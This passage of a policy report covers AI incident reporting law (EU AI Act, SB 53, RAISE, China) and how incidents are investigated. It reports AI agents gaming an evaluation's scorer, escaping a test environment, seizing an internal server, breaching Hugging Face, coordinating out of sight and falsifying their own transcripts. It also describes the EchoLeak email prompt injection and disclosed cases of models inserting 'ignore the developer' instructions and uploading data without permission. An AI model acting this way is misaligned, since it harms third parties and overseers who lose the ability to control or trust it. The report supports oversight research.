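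One explanation is that customers who receive a letter are left to protect themselves, while a company that must report to an official who can sue has a reason to improve its security beforehand. The study can't prove this, because states that change one part of a law often change other things at the same time. Complaints are also only a rough measure of identity theft, since a breach notice may prompt someone to complain.

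The result complicates the case for copying aviation's system, in which the recipient of the reports has no power to punish. But the two cases aren't directly comparable, because Kesari's study is about whether companies take more care when they know they will have to report. It doesn't show whether anyone learned from the reports. The study would also be hard to repeat for AI, because no agency has 20 years of comparable complaints about chatbots.

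### The EU's two sets of duties

The EU AI Act has separate reporting rules for AI systems and for the models inside them.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring or medical devices. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they happened. It must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. It can send an incomplete report first. It then has to investigate, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the authorities.

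Article 55 covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", a category that the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Their developers must report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, "without undue delay", but the Act does not specify a number of days.

The numbers come from the Code of Practice, a set of commitments that developers can sign to show they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025. Meta refused, so it has only the Act's vaguer wording to follow.

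| | Article 73: high-risk systems | Article 55 and the Code: models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The system's provider | The model's developer |
| Recipient | National market surveillance authority | AI Office |
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
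| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |
| Later reports | A complete report, if the first was incomplete | Updates at least every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident |

The deadlines in the table are the latest a company may report. They run from when the company becomes aware of the incident or, under the Code, of its model's involvement in it, so a company that doesn't look for incidents will seldom miss a deadline.

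The Commission published a draft reporting template and draft guidance for Article 73 in September 2025, and a template for models with systemic risk that November. Under the Code, developers should report the dates of the incident, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved and their response. They should also include a root cause analysis and any similar patterns they have noticed, including near misses.

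The two sets of rules also take effect at different times. Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from the same day, but in 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until those rules apply, there are few incidents that Article 73 would require anyone to report.

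The Act doesn't mention near misses, but Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that the Code's wider safety commitments refer to them in three places. For example, if near misses suggest that a model's risks are no longer acceptable, the developer must reassess its whole safety framework. Hennis, who runs an AI governance consultancy, compares this to a two-tier system in which developers track many events and report only the serious ones. The public doesn't see the lower tier, and a developer that judges its own near misses has some freedom to decide that they don't suggest unacceptable risks.

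Neither set of rules guarantees that an incident involving the supermarket's recipe assistant will be reported. If a forgotten allergy puts a shopper in hospital, that probably counts as serious harm to health and so meets the Act's definition of a serious incident. But a recipe assistant isn't a high-risk system, so Article 73 doesn't require the supermarket to report it. The developer may have to report it under Article 55, but only once it learns that its model was involved. The Code tells developers to make it easy for other companies and users to send them such information, but it can't require the supermarket to do so.

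### California, New York and Illinois

American states have focused on the developers of the largest models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police. Members of the public can also send reports to the Office of Emergency Services.

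The law also requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to regularly send the office a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. This gives the state some information before anything has gone wrong and partly covers events that happen before release, although a summary of risks is much less informative than a report of what an agent did.

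Fischer and Presta write that New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, both take effect at the beginning of 2027. Both laws shorten the deadline to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition of a reportable event. New York's reports will go to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers and has more experience regulating companies than an emergency agency.

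### China

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, are the oldest of these rules and differ the most from the others. They apply to companies that offer the public in mainland China services that generate text, images or other content. When such a company finds illegal content, it must promptly stop producing it, remove it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities. It must also report anyone who uses the service for illegal activities.

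Illegal content includes fraud and incitement to violence, but also material the government considers a threat to national unity or its own power. The duty is therefore a tool of censorship as well as safety. It would not cover a recipe with peanuts given to someone who can't eat them, because the recipe is dangerous but not illegal.

A more useful model for other countries is the requirement to set up a complaints channel, publish how it works and how long responses will take, and deal with the complaints received. Neither SB 53 nor Article 55 gives chatbot users as simple a way to complain.

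| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | China (2023 measures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models | Providers of generative AI services to the public |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | The relevant authorities |
| How fast | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours | "Promptly" |
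| What becomes public | An annual summary, without names, from 2027 | An annual report by the office | No publication of reports required |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Warnings, orders to correct or suspend the service, and penalties under other laws |

California exempts individual reports from public records requests. This should make developers more candid. But if only two or three incidents a year qualify, an anonymous summary will either contain almost nothing or make the companies easy to identify.

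### The Hugging Face breach

The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 was the first big test of these laws. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI.

In California, the result depended on how much harm the agents did. They reached five customer datasets, but nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below the level of a catastrophe. The only remaining clause was the one on models that deceive their developer. SB 53 makes an exception for deception in a test designed to provoke it, but OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, so the exception might not have applied. The deception would still have had to demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Breaking out of a closed environment and attacking a third party arguably demonstrated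 that risk, but the officials evidently did not read the clause so broadly.

The newer state laws would not have helped. Fischer and Presta write that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the states' definition of a reportable event, and a deadline of 72 hours instead of 15 days makes no difference if an event isn't reportable.

In the EU, Article 73 did not apply because the agents were not a high-risk system on the market. Article 55 was the relevant provision, but it is unclear whether it required OpenAI to report. Fischer and Presta note that the attack arguably caused none of the harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident. The Commission's guidelines do count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they aren't binding. The Code, which OpenAI signed, sets a five-day deadline for reporting such breaches and mentions cyberattacks by name, so a cautious lawyer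 would have advised OpenAI to report.

The stage and timing of the attack add further doubts. It took place during an evaluation, and the Act largely exempts research and testing before release. It also happened a few weeks before the Commission gained the power to impose fines on model developers.

The AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta. A broad reporting duty, or at least one that companies choose to read broadly, has the advantage of giving the authority a report it can challenge. California's emergency office received no report.

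OpenAI filed another EU report over a separate episode in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki. On 7 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed the filing and said that incident reports were "not just a tick-box", because a company must be precise about the measures it will take. Hennis doubts the wiki takeover met the Act's definition either. He thinks the Code made filing easier by stating that "reporting of a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing". Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said when the report arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether it came without undue delay.

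On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition law and asked the court to treat the company's conduct as a public nuisance. His office had announced its investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

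If the figures are right, an investigation found about three times as many incidents as the public knew about, even though the state already had an incident reporting law. The figures also fit the argument that the threshold is too high. But they are allegations in a lawsuit, and many of the 80 incidents may have done no harm.

In Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri disputed this account, saying the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. Pusateri also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack.

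The penalties seem small for a company of OpenAI's size. In its complaint, the state seeks $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted the 80 incidents as 80 violations by both, the penalties would total $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. A court could count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the conduct. The more important demand is for court orders that would change how OpenAI works.

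### The federal process in Washington

No US federal law clearly requires developers to report incidents like these. In October 2026 the government began building a reporting process anyway, but its two parts do not fit together very well.

The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA is voluntary. It sets out ten practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, and suggests that companies deploying such agents may want to follow them too. Most of the practices apply before anyone writes a report. Developers should give an agent only the access it needs, restrict it to an approved list of network addresses where possible, and be able to shut it down quickly. They should assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in a system's configuration. After an incident, they should preserve the evidence and strengthen their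 controls before letting agents resume work.

The last three practices cover reporting. A developer should coordinate with the parties affected, notify the government and share information with the public. Hoefer writes that the guidance creates channels for reporting incidents and near misses to the three agencies. It also recommends that developers set up channels through which outsiders can report incidents to them. This takes little effort and could save a lot of time, since a website owner who notices strange traffic from an AI agent may not know whom to contact.

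The other part is supposed to be compulsory. After the visa applications, the White House's Super Intelligence Force demanded that developers disclose incidents, which it described as a national security obligation (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the task force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The task force adopted a charter at its first formal meeting (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It also put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. The voluntary guidance came out the next day.

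A month later, the emphasis had moved from threats to encouragement. On 12 November the task force discussed how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to a Reuters story summarised in EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears Sunset* (2026). Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* adds that officials advised agencies to limit, for 12 months, the regulatory liability of companies that report. That would be a considerable change of policy, but the article is on a software company's blog, which is weak evidence for it. The same article says Michael was still working with AI companies on a standard way to report.

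In September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House committing them to several layers of controls and audits. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported on 6 December that the companies would hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and that standards for controlling AI and reviews by company boards would follow in January. An auditor who can read a developer's logs may find incidents that the developer missed or chose not to report. But hiring auditors doesn't create a reporting system, and it remains unclear what a developer must tell the government when its agent misbehaves, or how soon.

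### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's September brief was a response to these gaps in the state and EU rules. It makes seven recommendations:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to identify whose agent did something.
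5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Encourage early and candid reports by piloting safe harbours.
7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do it, and share the lessons across the industry.

The recommendation on training, evaluation and internal use has the most supporting evidence, since most of the serious cases of 2026 happened at those stages. SB 53 already covers these stages in principle. It is less certain whether EU law does, and an explicit rule would settle the question.

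The proposal on near misses would change more, but it might not do what its supporters expect. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did break in, so the attack was not a near miss in the ordinary sense. It failed California's test because the harm was too small. The most direct remedy would therefore be a lower threshold for actual harm, such as any unauthorised access to another organisation's systems. A rule on near misses would cover the attack only if legislators defined the term to mean a near catastrophe, and companies could argue for years about how close the attack came to one.

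Identifying agents matters because a company can't report an incident if it doesn't know it was involved, and victims need to know which company to complain to. When researchers at Transluce found suspicious activity on government websites, they could attribute only some of it to OpenAI. If agents carried a reliable identifier, website owners could send their logs straight to the right developer. Honest developers could adopt such identifiers fairly easily, but they wouldn't help against someone who strips them from an open-weight model.

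Rules on preserving data would make all the other duties easier to enforce. The Code asks signatories to keep records of serious incidents for at least five years. But a developer can do that only for events it has recognised as serious, and Anthropic took 72 days to notice the false tip to the Philadelphia police. A rule would have to require developers to keep ordinary records of what agents did long enough for incidents to be discovered late.

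GovAI also finds that the EU does not require an outside investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn. OpenAI chose to allow an outside investigation after the Hugging Face attack, but other developers may not.

### Cost, overload and rules that come too early

Companies can make several objections to all this, and experience with cybersecurity law gives some idea of how serious they are.

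Mandatory reporting can be expensive. When CISA proposed its rule for CIRCIA in 2024, it estimated that the rule could affect more than 316,000 organisations and produce about 210,000 reports over 11 years, at a total cost of $2.6 billion. That comes to roughly $12,000 per report, including the government's share and the time companies would spend reading the rule. This sum would be negligible for a frontier developer, but it might discourage a small deployer from looking closely for incidents.

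For this reason, starting with the developers would be reasonable. But Matias and Zhang are right that a system confined to the largest developers will miss a great deal. A short form for small companies would help, particularly if one report could satisfy several authorities. Sidhu and colleagues propose a common template, and Wei and Heim describe a "federated" approach in which governments, companies and nonprofits all use the same reporting standard. Agreeing on a standard now would be much easier than doing so after 22 agencies have each designed their own.

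The more convincing objection is that required reports would overload the agency receiving them. According to Wiley's February alert, businesses have complained that CIRCIA is too broad and would flood CISA with reports of minor incidents. The problem could be worse for AI. If near misses had to be reported, the tens of thousands of events that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining in September might all have needed a form. Kesari found that complaints rose where companies had to report low-risk breaches. That is another reason for caution, though the finding concerns notices to consumers, who may have stopped reading them.

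The industry's Frontier Model Forum has a narrower aim. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) calls for "timely notification of actionable information to the right sets of actors". A regulator could achieve something like this by asking for individual reports of serious events and quarterly totals for the rest. If escapes from test environments rose from 40 in one quarter to 400 in the next, the regulator could ask for details. The totals would be useful only if every company counted incidents the same way.

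The remaining objection is that it is too early to write rules. According to the federal guidance, new technical solutions are expected to keep changing the details of its practices. A definition is also hard to remove once it is in law. For example, New York and Illinois copied California's definition before a serious case had tested it, and when one occurred, the definition didn't cover it. SB 53 requires an annual review of what counts as a frontier model or developer, but not of what counts as an incident.

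This is a good argument for rules that are easy to revise, perhaps by letting an agency update the list of reportable events every year, but a weaker one for waiting. Congress passed CIRCIA in 2022 and left the details to CISA, and in November 2026 American power stations and hospitals still had no duty to report under it. AI developers have already had ample opportunity to show that voluntary disclosure works. According to Fischer and Presta, Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and Google told the public nearly two months later, when a newspaper asked about it.

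## Investigating causes

A report can establish that an incident happened without explaining why. Finding the cause often takes longer than a reporting deadline allows, and the company with the best evidence may also have the most to lose from the findings. Aviation has decades of practice in investigating incidents, but Wei and Heim describe the investigation of AI incidents as still immature.

### How the NTSB investigates

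The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aviation accidents in the United States and serious accidents in other kinds of transport. It began in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation, which also contains the FAA. A 1974 law made it fully independent because its investigators sometimes have to criticise the department's rules and inspectors. The president appoints its five members, and no more than three can belong to the same political party.

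After a crash, the airline must preserve the wreckage and its records until investigators take charge of them. Investigators can inspect the site, test parts and issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over documents or testify. The flight recorders record what the aircraft did and what the crew said.

The NTSB can't employ an expert on every aircraft, so it invites the companies involved to join the investigation as "parties". The FAA takes part by right. A manufacturer might send an engineer who knows the failed component, but it can't send a lawyer or an insurer. The parties help gather facts and can propose conclusions, while the NTSB's own staff do the analysis. The NTSB restricts what parties can publish, because they may be tempted to publicise whatever helps their case. In 2018 the board ended Tesla's participation in the investigation of a fatal crash because the company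 had released information that investigators had not yet checked.

The board has also investigated an AI failure. In March 2018 a test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. It was the first pedestrian death involving an autonomous vehicle. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The safety driver was looking at her phone.

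Board members vote in public on the "probable cause" of an accident. In the Uber case they chose the driver's failure to watch the road, and they listed the company's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors. An investigation that covered only the driver and the software would have missed the weak supervision.

The NTSB makes recommendations but can't fine anyone or ground an aircraft. The transport secretary must answer recommendations addressed to the department within 90 days but can reject them. US law also keeps the board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, although lawyers can use many of the underlying facts. These limits give companies some reason to cooperate, and they don't hide what went wrong from the public.

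### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The US government tried to create something similar for cybersecurity. In 2022 the Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board on President Biden's orders, with about 15 part-time members from government and industry. It published three reports. The first covered a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, and the second covered Lapsus$, a group of young hackers. The third, in 2024, explained how Chinese hackers had read the emails of senior US officials through Microsoft's email service.

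The Microsoft report is good evidence that outside investigation is valuable. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. Microsoft had published a likely explanation of how the hackers obtained a crucial digital key. It later told the board that this explanation was inaccurate, but took another four months to correct it publicly, after the board had asked about it repeatedly.

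Critics pointed out that the board had no power to issue subpoenas, so it depended on companies' goodwill. Some of its members worked for firms that competed with the companies under review. It was also part of a department with its own responsibilities for cybersecurity. The board never reviewed the SolarWinds hack of government agencies, although the president's order had named that review as its first task.

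In January 2025 the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including this board, which was investigating Chinese attacks on American telephone companies. An executive order had created the board, so a new administration could quickly remove all its members, whereas abolishing the NTSB would take an act of Congress.

### Three kinds of cause

Investigators of an AI incident also need a method for inferring causes from evidence. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, designed the GMF taxonomy to infer likely technical causes from public reports. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, ask what investigators could learn if they also had the private records.

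They divide causes into three groups. **System factors** come from how people built the AI system and are the same wherever it runs. They include training data, training methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and scaffolding (the software that connects the model to users and tools). **Contextual factors** are specific to a particular use, such as a vague request, a broken tool or a web page with false information. **Cognitive errors** are visible mistakes in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. The term doesn't imply that the agent has a humanlike mind.

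The forgotten peanut allergy could have a cause in any of these groups.

| Group | Possible cause of the satay recommendation | Records that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| System factor | The supermarket's software deletes the start of long conversations | System prompt, scaffolding logs, model version, log of recent changes |
| Contextual factor | The catalogue doesn't list peanuts among the sauce's ingredients | The shopper's messages, the data the assistant retrieved, tool versions and errors |
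| Cognitive error | The model received both facts and failed to connect them | Reasoning traces, answers and actions |

An investigator could start by checking the exact text that reached the model. If the text didn't mention the allergy, the supermarket's software probably caused the error. If it mentioned the allergy but the catalogue entry omitted peanuts, the catalogue was wrong and needs correcting. If it included both the allergy and the peanuts, the model made the mistake. The model's reasoning trace, which is text that some models write before they answer, might show whether it failed to consider the allergy or considered it but wrongly treated the sauce as safe.

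Reasoning traces are useful but unreliable evidence. Ezell and colleagues cite research showing that a trace does not always match the process that produced the answer. In other experiments, when developers penalised a model for writing about cheating, it learned to hide the cheating.

System factors can be hard to identify, even for the company that runs the model. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and the company suspected several changes that had each looked beneficial in isolation. A month later, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged genocide of white South Africans in unrelated conversations, which xAI was able to attribute to a single change in the system prompt.

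Ezell and colleagues think each report should include the version, the tools, and logs with the sensitive parts removed. The company should keep the full logs and a history of changes for investigators who ask. In severe cases, investigators may need secure access to the model to rerun the incident with the same version and settings.

### EchoLeak

Ezell and colleagues tried their method on EchoLeak, a 2025 security problem in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that could read users' work email. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data, even if the user did nothing. Microsoft fixed the problem after the researchers reported it. Ezell and colleagues treat EchoLeak as an incident, but in this report's terms it was a flaw, because they describe an attack by researchers and no harm to a customer.

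Public information was enough to suggest causes of all three kinds. Copilot's scaffolding failed to filter out the malicious instructions and then failed to stop the confidential data from leaving. The context included an inbox that an attacker could send email to. The model may have mistaken the attacker's instructions for the user's, or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway.

These two explanations would probably need different fixes. Engineers could label text from outsiders more clearly if the model failed to identify who was giving the instructions, but this might achieve little if it identified the source correctly and complied anyway. To decide between the explanations, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, and the model's reasoning and output. They would also need records of Microsoft's patch to judge whether it removed the cause or just blocked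 one version of the attack.

These records are more useful for finding out why an AI system failed than why a company let it fail. The framework has no separate category for the forms of organisational failure that the NTSB found at Uber. HFACS, an aviation scheme that Ezell and colleagues cite, has separate levels for organisational influences and unsafe supervision. Sidhu and colleagues would therefore also preserve organisational records, including who approved a decision and how staff were supposed to escalate a problem.

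### How the Hugging Face attack unfolded

Supervision mattered a great deal in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests how well models can exploit software flaws. The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August 2026. Its chronology starts well before the attack.

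| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May | During training, they left each other notes on an internal server that supplied software. Some reached the internet | An internal team noticed notes and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | They gained administrator control of the server | After an alert, on-call staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the test need not stop |
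| 4–7 July | Their heavy use made the server fail | Responders discovered the takeover, rebuilt the server and let cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8–10 July | They created a new message board, reached the internet again and found Hugging Face users' login credentials | OpenAI did not detect the new activity |
| 11–13 July | They broke into Hugging Face's production systems and copied four private code repositories | Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July |
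| 16–17 July | Some were still active inside OpenAI's systems | Hugging Face announced the breach. OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–21 July | They gained further control of OpenAI's research systems | An alert led OpenAI to investigate, connect the two cases and disclose its role |

Hugging Face detected the attack first but didn't know whose agents were responsible. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Hugging Face used an AI model to help reconstruct a timeline of about 17,600 logged events. It chose GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, because the guardrails on commercial models couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Running the model on its own machines also kept the stolen credentials in the logs within the company.

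OpenAI's alert on 19 July concerned its own systems. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had seen OpenAI's server name during its own investigation. Neither company identified the connection until they compared evidence.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the technical report that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warnings. The most striking warning came on 27 June, when responders had already connected the test, the message board and the suspicious network activity. OpenAI wrote that in early July its incident response leaders did not appreciate the message board's significance, and acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a quicker response.

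### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 July that the security firm CrowdStrike was helping to check what the agents had done, and that a board committee was overseeing the review. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, would investigate the agents' behaviour.

Under the terms described in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) could answer seven agreed questions: which models took part, what their instructions were, what they did, how they reasoned, whether there was any concealment, whether there was any collaboration, and whether the test itself had contributed. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the data came from 7 July or later.

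The three investigators worked at OpenAI for six days in total. They had planned on two, but OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data. They spoke to nine researchers and received a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI did not pay them, but it provided roughly $400,000 worth of computing for the analysis. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, and it removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model.

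Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could cheat it. In July, OpenAI had said that the agents were trying to steal solutions to the test, as The Decoder reported.

The chain of causes began with the test, in which roughly 30–40% of the targets were impossible to exploit in the permitted way. Agents assigned these targets began looking for ways to cheat, which led them to the shared server and to each other. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, so they searched Hugging Face for clues about how to fool the scorer.

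OpenAI's version of the test had no scorer that checked transcripts, so the agents could have earned full marks by submitting the answers they already had. In the terms used by Ezell and colleagues, the impossible tasks and the shared server were contextual factors, and the agents' belief that there was such a scorer was a cognitive error. System factors probably contributed too. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent and to collaborate, but how its training produced this behaviour was outside the investigators' remit.

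### Evidence that the agents could alter

An AI agent may tamper with the transcript of its own actions, whereas pilots do not normally alter the flight recorder. At least a fifth of the agents in the data expressed an interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of actions. All the examples that Wijk and colleagues found were obvious, small-scale trials, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones designed to be harder to find.

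Other evidence was incomplete. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and individual actions had no timestamps, so the investigators had to reconstruct them. They also found signs that agents had communicated in other places, though probably not often.

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. This was one of the two models involved in the attack, although it accounted for only about 5% of the agents. It made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. They didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

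These limits affect some findings more than others. Software could count messages on the board fairly reliably, and the investigators traced a random sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them. Conclusions about motive are less certain because they depend on excerpts an AI system selected from transcripts nobody had read in full.

### What NTSB powers would have added

An investigator with the NTSB's powers could have asked OpenAI for much more.

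| | METR and Redwood | An investigator with NTSB-style powers |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Seven agreed questions | Anything relevant to the cause |
| Period | 26 June to 13 July | May to late July |
| Records | Data that OpenAI supplied | Any relevant logs, by subpoena if necessary |
| Main model | No access | Tests on a preserved copy |
| People | Nine researchers | Anyone involved, under oath if necessary |
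| Publication | OpenAI could redact | The investigator decides, subject to laws on trade secrets |

Testimony from the on-call staff would have been especially valuable. They could have explained what they knew on 27 June, who else they told and whether they had the authority to stop an expensive test. An investigator could also have asked who approved the restart on 7 July and what evidence that person had seen.

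Wijk and colleagues had to infer the causes from transcripts because OpenAI had locked the model away. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. With access to the model, investigators could have repeated the test in a securely sealed environment without the impossible tasks, and again without the shared server. If the cheating had stopped only when they removed the impossible tasks, that would have been strong evidence that those tasks were a cause. Locking up a dangerous model is sensible, but investigators need a supervised way to examine it.

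### OpenAI's disclosure process

Outsiders had meanwhile investigated another case without access to OpenAI. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by AI agents on the German wiki and rebuilt deleted pages from its edit history. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intend.

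OpenAI published the framework on 16 September. According to *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), any employee can now flag a suspected case for the safety and alignment teams, which assign it to one of three tracks. OpenAI aims to disclose a case within six business days if it is ready, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations, which generally involve other organisations, take longer. The company may publish a first notice before it finishes investigating, but legal or security concerns can delay the details. Employees who think a case should be public can appeal to senior leaders if reviewers overrule them.

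OpenAI released six cases with the framework:

- An unreleased model added instructions to its own working summaries, including some to ignore the developer's messages. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.
- During training, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to conceal mistakes, invented missing historical data and hid mismatches between sources.
- A model looked for other people's exposed access keys, then fabricated company earnings when it couldn't obtain the real figures.
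- Models twice uploaded task material to public websites without asking the user.
- Models in separate training samples exchanged requests and answers through the internal software server.
- Agents working together uploaded a workbook to public websites despite instructions to use only local files.

The targets are short, but most of the delay can come before anyone notices a case, as with the false tip to the Philadelphia police. The uploads without permission happened in October and January, so the public heard about the first one about 11 months later. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes all six cases as behaviour the company had observed in the previous six months. That could be consistent with the October date if OpenAI discovered the upload long after it happened.

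The framework covers cases like the wiki takeover, which doesn't clearly fit any reporting category in the EU's code of practice, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. But OpenAI decides which track a case belongs on, when the investigation is complete and what to leave out.

### Who should investigate

Companies will have to investigate most AI incidents themselves, because there are too many for anyone else to handle. They also know their systems and can start within minutes. A company can be candid about its failures, too. OpenAI's own report revealed more about the missed warnings than the independent report did, though partly because OpenAI had excluded that subject from the independent inquiry.

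But outsiders can't tell when it has been. OpenAI says that its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This may well be true, but the METR and Redwood investigators were not allowed to assess the planned remedies. The Microsoft case shows how long a company can leave a mistaken public explanation uncorrected when nobody has the standing to question it.

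An inquiry that depends on the company's permission is only a partial solution. Wijk and colleagues corrected the account of the agents' motive, were open about the limits of their work, and thought it set an excellent precedent. But an investigator who hopes for access to the next incident has a reason to avoid offending the company, even if neither side mentions it. The company can also choose which incidents outsiders see. METR had recommended investigating how training gives rise to such behaviour, but its agreement with OpenAI left this out, among other subjects.

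Regulators and prosecutors can compel a company to answer, as California did with its subpoena, but a company that fears penalties has less reason to be candid.

The legal scholar Michael Chatzipanagiotis has argued for aviation-style investigation authorities under the EU AI Act. EU aviation law already requires safety investigators to be independent of the regulator and to investigate solely to prevent future accidents. But under Article 73 of the AI Act, providers investigate their own serious incidents and report to an authority that can penalise them. A separate investigator would add the missing independence, as would the independent inquiries GovAI has proposed.

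Few governments have the expertise this plan requires, which is the best objection to it. Ezell and colleagues warn that regulators with access to confidential evidence may not have the skills to analyse it. Twenty-seven national authorities would compete for the same few specialists, so a single European body, perhaps attached to the AI Office but independent of it, would be more practical. It could copy the NTSB's party system by borrowing engineers from the developer but doing the analysis itself. Its mandate would also need to include training and evaluation, because Article 73 did not cover the Hugging Face attack.

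Such a body could investigate perhaps a handful of cases a year, which is tolerable if it chooses them itself. It could choose some because they are severe and others because the same near miss keeps happening at different companies. For the rest, it could check a random sample of the companies' own investigations against the original logs. It would need AI to read those logs, preferably a model not made by the company under investigation.

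## Counting incidents and estimating how many are missed

An investigation can explain why one incident happened, but finding out whether similar incidents are becoming more common requires counting them. The counts are easy to misread because people report only some incidents. One of the best-studied examples is in aviation, where airports, pilots and airlines have reported wildlife strikes (collisions between aircraft and birds or other animals) for decades.

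### Why more reports need not mean more danger

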